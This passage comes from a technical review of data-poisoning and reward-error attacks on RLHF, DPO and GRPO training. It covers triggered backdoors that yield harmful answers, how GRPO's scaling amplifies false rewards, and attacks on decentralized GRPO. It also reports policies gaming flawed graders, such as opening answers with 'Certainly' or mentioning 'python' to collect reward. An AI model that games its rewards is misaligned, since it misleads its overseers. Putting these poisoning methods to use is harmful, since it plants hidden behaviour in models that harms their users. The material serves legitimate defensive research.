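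*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows that for log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features up to a normalizing term, flipping one label shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed vector. This vector is β times the difference between the two responses' features, so the shift is the same whether the policy never complies or often does.

The same theorem seems to conflict with one of Pathmanathan and colleagues' results. In the theorem, a smaller β weakens each flip, so an attacker may need more flips to cancel a given gradient. In their experiments, a smaller β made DPO easier to poison. The optimizer probably explains the difference. They used RMSprop, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so multiplying the whole gradient by a constant has almost no effect. β still matters because a smaller value puts the optimum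 further from the reference policy.

Choosing which pairs to poison helped the attacker far less against the PPO pipeline. Rando and Tramèr simulated an attacker who poisons only the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness. At 0.5% poison, the resulting reward model resisted the trigger better than one trained with random flips (49% accuracy against 43%), but at 3% it resisted less (29% against 38%). Pathmanathan and colleagues interpret the PPO results as showing no gain from selection, and suspect that PPO's two stages of learning weaken an efficient attack. That is plausible, since the selected responses train only the reward model, and the policy must then find similar responses on its own.

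Selecting the most influential pairs for DPO also requires access to the model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, but Llama 2's top pairs had almost no overlap with theirs.

### Comparing the setups

The table compares the main results. The last column gives the smallest poisoned fraction, of those tested, at which each study reports a clear effect.

| Study | Optimizer and policy | Target behavior | Flipped pairs | Fraction needed |
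|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO, Llama 2 7B and 13B | Harmful answers with a trigger | Random | 5%, or 3% with two passes or one topic |
| Wang and colleagues | PPO, LLaMA 7B | Longer answers | Selected | 3% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | PPO, four models up to 8B | Harmful answers with a trigger | Random | No effect at 5% with clean SFT data |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, three 7B models | Harmful answers with a trigger | Random | 4–5% |
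| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, three 7B models | Harmful answers with a trigger | Selected | About 0.5% |

The first and third rows reflect the disagreement about whether poisoning the reward model's data alone is enough. The poisoned pairs in Rando and Tramèr's SFT data may help explain it. Models trained only with SFT on data with 5% or 10% poison did not show the backdoor on new prompts, and Rando and Tramèr credit PPO with making it generalize. But PPO reuses the training prompts, on which SFT had trained the policy to imitate the harmful answer, so the base rate of harmful answers during PPO may have been far higher than on new prompts. PPO could then have amplified a memorized behavior and spread it to other prompts through the shared weights.

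If so, the 5% threshold depends partly on poison in the SFT data and would be higher with clean SFT data. Measuring how often the SFT models comply with the poisoned training prompts before PPO begins would settle this. Clean SFT data protects against behaviors that it makes rare, but being clean is not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues' policy started from clean data, and PPO still lengthened its answers.

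The base rate might also come from poison planted before SFT. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of a 4-billion-parameter model and counted an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts worked. The success rate was 0.2% after pretraining, 22.5% after SFT, 24.2% after DPO and 20.0% after GRPO. These figures come from a single training run without a poisoned reward model, but they show that a backdoor can survive preference training and GRPO largely intact. If the attacker also corrupted the reward model, PPO would then have samples of the backdoored behavior to amplify.

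### A fraction or a number

These thresholds are all percentages, so they may not carry over to much larger datasets. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that in pretraining the number of poisoned documents matters, not their percentage. One of its pretraining sets contained only 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens. If the same held for preference data, the 2,100 pairs that defeated Rando and Tramèr's pipeline would also be enough in a dataset of a million pairs, where they would make up about 0.2%.

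Rando and Tramèr found that the fraction of poisoned data matters more than the count, but this doesn't rule out that the count matters too. They compared two passes over the same poisoned prompts with one pass over a larger number of them, and never changed the size of the dataset. The count may matter for a triggered attack because no honest pair contains the trigger, so no amount of honest data directly contradicts the poisoned pairs. Updates on ordinary prompts could still interfere with the attack through shared weights.

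An attack without a trigger has to outweigh honest comparisons on the same kinds of prompt, so the fraction of poisoned data matters more. This fits Wang and colleagues' results, in which flipping 1% of their large dataset (about 3,300 pairs) failed, while flipping 5% of the smaller Anthropic dataset (about 2,100 pairs) succeeded. Attacking DPO without a trigger took an even larger fraction. Even when they selected which pairs to flip, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the data to match the effect of randomly flipping 50%.

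### Larger models

The PPO experiments above stop at 13 billion parameters, the largest size that Wang and colleagues had the resources to train. Rando and Tramèr's two policy sizes became vulnerable at the same poisoned fraction. Evidence from larger models comes from DPO. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models of up to 32 billion parameters. One of its attacks edited the preferred responses in 3% of the Anthropic preference pairs to mention a brand or political topic, and appended "What do you think?" to those prompts as the trigger. The SFT data was clean.

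With the trigger present, poisoned models mentioned the target entity more often than models trained on clean data. Averaged over four entities, the increase was 8 percentage points for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters), 31 for the 7B model, 78 for the 14B model and 54 for the 32B model. In the Llama 2 family, it was 67 points for the 7B model and 12 for the 13B model. Model size alone predicts little. The effect of the same dose also varied widely between entities within one model, with Llama 2 7B mentioning Tesla 4 points more often and Trump 96 points more often.

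*PoisonBench*, by Fu and colleagues, also reports a log-linear relationship between the poisoned fraction and the size of the effect, so even a small fraction may have some effect. This curve is smoother than the sudden emergence at 5% in Rando and Tramèr's PPO models, which may be partly because the two papers measure different things. How often a model mentions an entity can rise by a few points at a time, whereas an average harmfulness score hardly moves when only 1 or 2% of answers have changed. Counting harmful answers among many samples per prompt would show whether PPO has a true threshold or a slow rise that is too small to detect with one answer to each of 224 prompts.

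## How GRPO's within-group scaling treats false rewards

Under PPO, a false reward has to pass through a value function that may take a long time to learn about the trigger. GRPO has no value function and compares each response with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. In a group of G responses with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = ( r_i − m ) / s

where m is the mean of the group's scores and s is their standard deviation. G is commonly 8 or 16. Subtracting the mean removes some false rewards altogether, and dividing by the standard deviation limits what a very large one can do. The same division can give a false reward of a hundredth of a point as much influence as one of ten points.

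### False rewards that cancel or hit a ceiling

If a poisoned reward model adds 5 points to every response whose prompt contains the trigger, including refusals, GRPO's advantages don't change. Every score in the group rises by 5, and so does the mean, while the standard deviation stays the same. Under PPO, the same shift distorts the updates until the value function learns to predict it.

The false reward therefore matters only when a group contains both target responses and others. If all eight responses refuse a harmful request, the group provides no information about complying. At a base rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups contain only refusals. If all eight comply, they all earn the false reward and it cancels. Once 99% of triggered responses comply, this happens in 92% of groups. The false reward then has little effect, while any KL penalty keeps pulling the policy back.

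Unanimous groups are common in ordinary training too. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 maths problems that 44% of groups of 8 would contain only right answers or only wrong ones. When a checker scores each answer 1 or 0, such a group produces no update. A reward model gives finer scores, so eight refusals still produce an update in favor of the better-scored ones. The false reward affects that update only if the reward model also gives some of it to hesitant refusals.

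Dividing by the group's standard deviation also limits any one response's advantage to √(G − 1), however large its false reward. The advantages in a group sum to zero and their squares sum to G. If one response has advantage a, the other G − 1 advantages sum to −a, so their squares sum to at least a²/(G − 1). Then a² + a²/(G − 1) cannot exceed G, so a cannot exceed √(G − 1). The limit is 2.65 for a group of 8 and 3.87 for a group of 16. Some implementations compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator, which lowers the limit slightly, to 2.47 for a group of 8.

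### A hundredth of a point

Suppose seven responses in a group of 8 have the same score, and a poisoned reward model scores the eighth 0.01 higher. The eighth response is then 0.00875 above the group mean, and the standard deviation is 0.0033. Dividing the distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives the eighth response an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of 8, and the other seven get −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the eighth response had scored 10 points higher, because the distance and the standard deviation would both be a thousand times larger.

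Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation and uses r_i − m as the advantage. The eighth response then gets an advantage of 0.00875 when its lead is 0.01 and 8.75 when its lead is 10.

These advantages determine how fast a rare behavior grows. If the policy shows the behavior with a small probability p, a group contains one instance with probability of about G · p, and that instance, with advantage A, contributes A/G to the group's average update. The log-odds of the behavior therefore rise at a rate of about p · A. Starting from 0.1%, GRPO brings the behavior to 50% in a training time of about 390, in the same units as the earlier waiting times, whatever the size of the false reward. Dr. GRPO needs about 1,150/D, where D is the false reward, which gives 115,000 for 0.01 points, 580 for 2 points and 115 for 10 points. At equal learning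 rates, GRPO's division speeds up the behavior's growth when the false reward is smaller than about 3 points and slows it down when the reward is larger.

The size of the false reward also doesn't affect where training ends up. Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges a small reward but not the KL penalty, which GRPO usually keeps outside the advantage. With a penalty strength of 0.3 and a base rate of 0.1%, exponential tilting would leave the behavior at 0.1% for a false reward of 0.01, raise it to 44% for 2 points, and make it nearly universal for 10 points. With GRPO, groups of 8 and otherwise tied scores, the reward and the penalty balance at about 36% in all three cases.

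Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, typically between 0.000001 and 0.0001. At 0.0001, the advantage falls to half its maximum when the false reward is about 0.0003 points, so the constant prevents magnification only for extremely small errors.

GRPO's within-group scaling is useful when good answers are rare. Bay and Yearick prove that with rewards of 0 and 1, the size of a GRPO group's update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of rewarded responses and G is the group size. For Dr. GRPO, it is proportional to the square of that quantity. A group with one rewarded response in eight thus gets an update 66% as large as an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. GRPO gives the same boost to a rare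 poisoned behavior that gets rewarded, because the scaling depends only on how many responses in the group are rewarded.

Larger groups further amplify the falsely rewarded behavior. When scores are tied, its growth rate equals the ceiling, which rises from 2.65 at G = 8 to 7.9 at G = 64. The behavior then grows about three times as fast per training step, but each step needs eight times as many samples.

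### When honest scores vary

Learned reward models rarely give exact ties. Suppose the seven honest responses score −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the eighth response would score 0 without the poison. For false rewards of different sizes, the table compares the eighth response's advantage here with its advantage in the tied case. The last column gives the difference in advantage between the best and worst honest responses under GRPO.

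| False reward | GRPO, others tied | GRPO, others spread out | Dr. GRPO, either case | Best minus worst honest response, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.65 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 3.21 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 1.53 | 1.75 | 2.62 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 2.55 | 8.75 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 875 | 0.009 |

GRPO magnifies a false reward more when the honest scores in a group are closer together. If the honest scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, a false reward of 0.01 is negligible, and GRPO treats small and moderate false rewards almost the same way Dr. GRPO does. If the honest scores differ by only a thousandth of a point, the same 0.01 outweighs the honest differences.

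A large false reward also damages what the policy learns about honest answers. With no false reward, the best honest response in this example would have an advantage of 1.60. A 10-point false reward cuts this to 0.07, and one above 12 points makes it negative, so training lowers the probability of the best honest answer. In Dr. GRPO the advantage turns negative at the same point, because the false reward raises the group mean by the same amount. But Dr. GRPO keeps the full 3-point difference between the best and worst honest responses, so it lowers the best one less than the other honest ones. Its weakness, also visible in the table, is that it doesn't limit the advantage of the poisoned response.

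### What happens to real reward-model scores

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines how a false reward reduces the contrast between honest responses. The team took scores that InternLM2, a learned reward model, had given to a policy's maths answers, selected 5,000 groups of 16, and shifted one score in each group. With a shift of about 4.7 points, four times the scores' standard deviation across all prompts (1.165), the typical group's standard deviation grew 6.9-fold, and the other 15 responses kept only 14.5% of the original differences between their advantages. A shift of 18.6 points left 3.6%. The team did not retrain a policy on the altered scores, so the effect on the model is unknown.

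Another of their measurements matters more for moderate false rewards. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.165 overall, but the median standard deviation within a group was only about 0.165. Most of the variation was between prompts, which GRPO ignores. Suppose one response in a typical group of 16 gets a false reward of 1 point. A PPO setup that divides rewards by their overall standard deviation would give it a lead of 0.86. GRPO divides by the group's own standard deviation, which the false reward has raised to about 0.29, and gives the response an advantage of about 3.2. This is already most of the maximum possible advantage for a group of 16, which is 3.87.

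Li, Tian and colleagues' remedy measures each score's distance from a robust estimate of the group's center and passes that distance through a function that levels off at 1 point. After the 18.6-point shift, the honest responses kept 52% of their contrast instead of 3.6%. This protects learning from the honest responses but barely reduces the poisoned response's advantage. With a false reward of 2 points in a typical group, that advantage would fall only from about 3.7 to about 3.3, because limiting the large score also shrinks the standard deviation that divides it.

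In full training runs, their method beat the unmodified baseline in all 20 comparisons. The average gains were larger with the learned reward model (4.0 and 2.0 points for the two policies) than with a rule-based checker (2.1 and 1.3), which is consistent with the idea that outlying scores do more harm when a model produces them. However, most of the gain came from a separate change to how the method weighs whole responses. Changing only the advantages added 1.0 point.

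### Evidence on dropping the division

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GRPO with and without the division. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with groups of 8, scoring the responses with a learned reward model, Athene-RM-8B. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 52.6% without the division and 48.7% with it. On a set of creative-writing prompts, its win rate was 68.1% without the division and 61.1% with it, though the reported uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. The team trained only one model per setting. When they combined the reward with a measure of how much the responses differed in meaning, dropping the division still helped on AlpacaEval but made almost no difference to creative writing.

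One explanation for the gain treats each score as true quality plus random noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 on two prompts, while the responses' true quality has a standard deviation of 2 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The scores then have standard deviations of about 2.02 and 0.32. Dr. GRPO weights the first prompt about six times as heavily as the second. GRPO rescales both to the same size, even though 90% of the variance on the second prompt is noise. The same rescaling amplifies a false reward, which doesn't average out as noise does because it favors the same behavior in every group.

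Li, Zhang and colleagues found that dividing by the group's standard deviation made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards on maths problems. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a reason in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. If rewards are 0 or 1, any group of 8 that contains both has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division changes the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51, a limit that does not apply to fractional rewards.

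In their own case, they reward a film recommendation model for naming titles that Reddit users suggested in reply to the same request. Suppose 40 people replied, and the reward for a title is the share of them who named it. If one list in a group names a title with a single vote and the other lists name no suggested titles, the first list gets the same advantage as if all 40 people had suggested its title. One dishonest respondent could then influence that group as much as 40 people who agreed.

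The practical evidence on fractional rewards is mixed. One of their runs with averaged votes and per-group division broke down after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence jumped from 0.6 to 47. After they added a control on list length, a run on a different model trained normally and did as well as one with 0-or-1 rewards. Per-group division helped in that setting. They describe the forty-fold amplification as a worst case.

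GRPO divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) shows that without this division, the part of a prompt's gradient that comes from the reward is at most a constant times that standard deviation. A false reward of 0.01 in an otherwise tied group of 8 could therefore produce a gradient of at most 0.33% of the constant. With the division, the advantages have a standard deviation of 1, so by the same inequality the limit becomes the constant itself. A prompt whose responses score almost identically can then move the model as much as any other.

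They use this to explain why agents trained by reinforcement learning can drift into reasoning that ignores the input. When they sorted prompts by reward variance, the gradient from the reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. To prevent the drift, they train only on the prompts with the highest reward variance in each iteration. This would remove prompts on which the division magnifies tiny differences. The filter could backfire when the false reward is larger, because such a reward raises the variance of any group that contains both poisoned and honest responses, and the filter would tend to keep those groups.

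### Whether GRPO is robust by construction

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it resistant to preference poisoning. They assume rule-based rewards and a single trusted party that runs the training. Their claim fails when GRPO optimizes a learned reward model, as in the experiments with Athene-RM-8B and InternLM2.

Nobody seems to have published a GRPO run against a reward model trained on poisoned preferences, so the amount of poison needed to corrupt GRPO is unknown. It is plausibly no harder to corrupt than PPO, partly because it samples several answers per prompt. If 0.1% of answers were harmful at the start, one pass of PPO over Rando and Tramèr's 2,100 triggered prompts would sample about two harmful answers, and GRPO with groups of 8 would sample about 17.

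GRPO also applies one advantage to every token in a response, as Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) point out in *Hail to the Thief*, so the first token of a long harmful answer gets full credit at once. PPO gives that token almost no credit until the value function has learned about the trigger. Refusals of the same request tend to resemble one another, so their scores are probably close together, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges a false reward most when the other scores are close. The ceiling on advantages limits the attacker only when the false reward is several points or more.

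The two published attacks on GRPO do not corrupt the reward. Blagoev and colleagues studied decentralized training, in which participants generate responses, share them and update their own copies of the model. One in four participants was malicious and shared responses that a rule-based checker correctly accepted but that also contained unwanted content. After about 40 iterations, nearly all the honest participants' responses contained a planted phrase. A planted arithmetic error appeared in about 90%, and an unwanted code library appeared in just over half of the responses to programming tasks. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the attack.

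The attack succeeded without any base rate because GRPO was no longer learning only from the policy's own samples, but also from malicious responses that came from outside it. One defense that Blagoev and colleagues tested partly restores the limit to the policy's own samples. Each participant rejects a shared response if any token is not among the 50 most likely at that point under the participant's own copy of the model. This stopped the planted phrase and the code library. It failed against the arithmetic error, which the model could plausibly write itself, and against an attack that lengthened responses by selecting the longest ones the model had produced.

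In the prompt-only attack by Guo and colleagues, the checker judged the task answers correctly, but the responses it rewarded on the attacker's prompts tended to be harmful. The attack needed 200 prompts in training sets of 8,000 to 13,000. On prompts without the trigger, the models' safety scores stayed within 0.6 points of those of models trained on clean data, and accuracy on ordinary tasks was about the same, so a developer who watched only those measures would see a normal run.

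The ordinary prompts did little to dilute the attack in these experiments. Models trained on the mixed data gave harmful responses to triggered prompts about as often as models trained only on the attacker's prompts, and the rates differed by less than 4 percentage points in every case. This may be partly because GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so rewards for ordinary prompts never affect the mean or standard deviation used to scale a triggered response's reward. Training on ordinary prompts could still weaken the behavior through the shared weights.

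## Random reward errors compared with consistent ones

Reward models and automatic checkers make many mistakes that no attacker planted, and reinforcement learning usually works anyway. Suppose each mistake pushes the policy one unit in a random direction. After 10,000 mistakes, the pushes mostly cancel and typically add up to about 100 units. If every mistake pushes in the same direction, they add up to 10,000 units.

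Two checkers with the same error rate can have very different effects on the policy. Suppose the first accepts 10% of wrong answers at random. It accepts wrong answers that open with "Certainly" as often as other wrong answers, so the policy gains nothing by using the word. The second accepts every wrong answer that opens with "Certainly" and no other wrong answers. If 10% of wrong answers open that way, its error rate is also 10%, but the policy can earn the reward for any wrong answer by opening with that word.

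### A grader with two error rates

The simplest model covers a grader that gives each answer 1 or 0. Its false-positive rate a is the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and its false-negative rate b is the chance that it rejects a correct one. If errors depend on nothing else, correct answers earn 1 − b on average and wrong answers earn a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

J is known in statistics as Youden's index. A perfect grader has J = 1, and one that guesses by coin toss has J = 0. When J is negative, wrong answers earn more reward than correct ones on average.

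If the grader passes 10% of wrong answers (a) and fails 20% of correct ones (b), correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong answers earn 0.1, so the gap J is 0.7. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, the grader makes at least one mistake 73% of the time, so a single group is unreliable. Averaged over many groups, the policy still receives 70% of the signal it would get from an error-free grader under Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards.

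*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) derives a second factor, which comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The signal is multiplied by J · s/s′, where s is the standard deviation of the clean rewards and s′ that of the noisy ones. At the same error rates, GRPO keeps 70% of the signal on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 56% on one it solves 10% of the time, and 23% on one it solves 1% of the time. Noise slows learning most on the hardest prompts because a clean grader would give their rare correct answers a very large advantage.

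*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models this over a whole training run. In its model, the log-odds of a wrong answer fall at a rate of p(1 − p)J/s′, where p is the current share of wrong answers. This is the plain-gradient rule for rare behaviors with J/s′ in place of the false reward D. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise only delays their disappearance. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

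With a KL penalty, random reward errors lower the policy's final accuracy instead of only slowing training. The tilted optimum multiplies the initial odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β). At β = 0.3, a policy that starts with 10% correct answers would reach 76% with a perfect grader but only 53% with J = 0.7, however long it trains. El Mansouri and colleagues prove the corresponding result for GRPO. The penalty also limits the damage when J is negative, because the policy then settles at an intermediate share of wrong answers.

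### Experiments with random flips

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems using GRPO with groups of 8 and no KL penalty. Unit tests decided whether each program was correct, and the team then flipped verdicts at random, independently for each response. They ran every setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The starting model solved about 12.8% of the 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

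| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The run with J = 0.7 gained 5.8 points, close to 70% of the clean run's 8.0. All runs were short, so the experiment can't show that noisy runs would eventually catch up.

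At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The paper links this to its formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster progress when there are no false negatives, the opposite of the result. The reward's standard deviation early in training is a better explanation. If the model solves 12.8% of attempts on every problem, J/s′ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. When a grader accepts 70% of wrong answers, the few correct answers make up only a small share of those it accepts.

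The run at J = −0.1 moved in the predicted direction, but much faster than predicted. Under the same formula, its initial push should be about a fifteenth as strong as the clean run's, yet it lost 12.6 points while the clean run gained 8. Rad and colleagues suggest that answers may have grown past the length limit. The training software gives such answers zero reward, which would push J down further.

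El Mansouri and colleagues found that the same error rates can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. They flipped rewards at random with a = 10% and b = 20% and trained with Dr. GRPO and a KL penalty. On grade-school word problems, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 69.4% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 65.7% to 59.8% for Llama-3.2-1B. On the harder MATH benchmark, Qwen3-4B lost 12.8 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 1.8. Across all their settings the loss ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, so J alone doesn't predict the size of the loss.

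Their correction subtracts a from each reward and divides the result by J. At the rates above, an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, so correct answers again average 1 and wrong ones 0. The correction raised accuracy in every Dr. GRPO setting they tested. GRPO needs another change, because its own division would cancel the correction.

Under Dr. GRPO, the subtraction cancels within the group, so the correction in effect multiplies every reward by 1/J, or 1.43 here. Relative to the KL penalty, this is equivalent to lowering β. The correction restores a signal that random errors have weakened, but it would also enlarge a consistent false reward by 43%.

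### The claim that training survives 40% flipped rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B while randomly flipping the rewards on 40% of questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with about 76% without flips. The low starting accuracy suggests that part of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format, which a noisy reward can also teach.

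*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that the team used PPO in the experiment and flipped verdicts by question, so every answer to an affected question got the wrong verdict. With 50% of questions flipped, the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J averages 0.4 there and the theory predicts slower learning.

When rewards are flipped by question, the policy gets the same error every time it answers a given question. At a 40% flip rate, J is −1 on two fifths of the questions and +1 on the rest, for an average of 0.2. A policy that could treat each question separately would learn to answer two fifths of them wrongly. The Qwen model probably avoided this because it uses the same weights for every question. The flipped rewards favored any answer except the right one, so they gave the model no common pattern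 to learn, while the unflipped rewards all favored sound calculation. In the small multiplication network described earlier, wrong answers also faded when the reward accepted a different one for each prompt.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers, so J was zero. The model's MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. They attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping, which can strengthen behaviors the model already has even when the reward carries no information.

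*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this explanation and attributes the gains from random rewards to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the same model improved steadily with correct rewards, became unstable with random ones, and collapsed quickly with inverted ones. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards produced small gains or made performance worse in Llama and OLMo2 models, and they consider the cause unsettled.

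### The reply: wrong answer keys

In March 2026, Zhu and Kang challenged both findings in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They examined a dataset of supposedly wrong answer keys that Shao and colleagues had built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mistakes. In a random sample of 20 keys, 8 were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed the correct keys using GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a language-model judge and manual inspection, which excluded 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

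They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO in groups of 16. Compared with training on clean keys, training on only wrong keys lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two sets of competition problems. The model did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average drop in accuracy across the benchmarks was 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 with 100%, and Zhu and Kang found no safe level of noise. With 50% wrong keys, five modified algorithms, including one designed to correct reward noise, did no better than ordinary GRPO.

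The team also tested human errors. They corrected 372 of 600 examples in BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and the corrected versions. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original version.

When a question has a wrong key, the grader makes the same errors on it every time. It rejects every correct answer, so b is 100% and J equals −a, where a is the share of wrong answers that match the key. If 30% of the model's wrong answers match, J is −0.3. The wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, so the model already gave the rewarded answers often. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong keys than with clean ones. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the policy earns rewards for answers it already favors and stops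 exploring others.

Random keys hurt accuracy more than the theory predicts. When the key was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, almost no answer matched, so J was close to zero, but accuracy still fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model. GRPO's within-group scaling may partly explain the drop, because a single lucky guess grouped with 15 rejected answers gets the maximum advantage of 3.87.

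The measured losses in this dispute are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues lost about 4 points with 40% of questions flipped, and the modified algorithms in Zhu and Kang's tests trailed clean training by 3.1 to 7.3 points when 50% of the answer keys were wrong. Zhu and Kang's stronger objection concerns the kind of noise. Real graders usually apply a fixed rule to a fixed key, so they repeat an error each time the policy gives the same answer, and random flips don't reproduce this repetition.

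### The errors that do the most damage

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they also lower the final accuracy when training is short or includes a KL penalty. Errors tied to particular questions cause gradual losses. The most harmful errors are false positives that the policy can trigger through something it writes.

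In a controlled study, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic tasks with graders that wrongly accepted certain answers. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean grader. When it accepted answers opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the trick worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, because it offered too little advantage over honest answers. The damage followed p · D, the product of the trick's starting frequency (p) and its advantage (D), which governs the early growth of a rare behavior.

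Unaltered graders produced similar failures. In one run, a language-model judge tended to accept any response that began like a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed on maths problems, mostly into empty answers.

| What the grader gets wrong | What the errors have in common | Result in these studies |
|---|---|---|
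| Random verdicts, drawn anew for each response | Nothing | Slower learning, often a lower endpoint |
| All verdicts on some questions | Only the question | Small loss for a Qwen model, collapse for a Llama model |
| Answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes | The question and an answer the model favors | Loss of 1.5 to 9.8 points |
| Any response with a certain word or opening | A feature the policy can write on any question | Stalled progress or collapse |

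The effect of errors also depends on whether they flip individual verdicts or whole groups. Gupta and Joshi cite a coding study by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run. GRPO's scaling probably explains the difference. In a group where every answer is wrong, flipping one verdict gives that answer the maximum advantage, whereas flipping every verdict leaves the answers tied and produces no update.

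### Poison looks like mild noise on average

Suppose honest annotators prefer a refusal to a harmful answer in 90% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score refusals 2.2 points higher. If an attacker flips 5% of the labels at random, the labels favor refusals in 86% of comparisons and the gap shrinks to 1.8 points. If the attacker instead flips every label on prompts that contain a trigger, and these also make up 5% of the data, the model still scores refusals 2.2 points higher on ordinary prompts but scores them 2.2 points lower on triggered ones.

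Rando and Tramèr's reward models show the same split. For a grader that picks the better of two responses, the natural counterpart of J is twice its accuracy minus 1. With 5% poison, their 7-billion-parameter reward model has an index of 0.49 on ordinary prompts and −0.44 on triggered ones. If 5% of prompts contain the trigger, the average is 0.44, compared with 0.46 for the clean reward model. A developer who measured only the average would conclude that the reward model had become slightly noisier.

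With 0.5% poison, the index on triggered prompts was already −0.15, yet the backdoor did not persist through PPO, probably because margins were small and harmful samples were rare. Rando and Tramèr suggested tolerance of random noise as a reason for PPO's resistance, but that tolerance requires a positive index, and the index on triggered prompts is negative.

Triggered poisoning also differs from scattered wrong answer keys. Wrong keys reward a different mistake on each question, so the resulting updates have little in common. With a trigger, the same word appears in many prompts and the poisoned reward model favors the same kind of answer to all of them, so the updates reinforce one another through the shared weights. An attack without a trigger is more like the "python" case, because the policy can earn the false reward on any prompt by changing only its own text.

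The index can also change during training. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the second checker also rejects 20% of correct answers at random, so its overall J is 0.7 before training. A wrong answer that opens with "Certainly" always earns 1, while a correct answer without the word earns 0.8 on average. If the policy learns to open every wrong answer that way, the false-positive rate rises from 10% to 100% and J falls to −0.2, even though the checker hasn't changed.

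### From rule-based graders to learned reward models

Most of this evidence comes from right-or-wrong rewards, and 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The sign rule should carry over to learned reward models in a modified form. Within any set of prompts, early training depends on whether target responses score higher on average than the alternatives. Three differences make learned reward models more vulnerable than experiments with random flips suggest.

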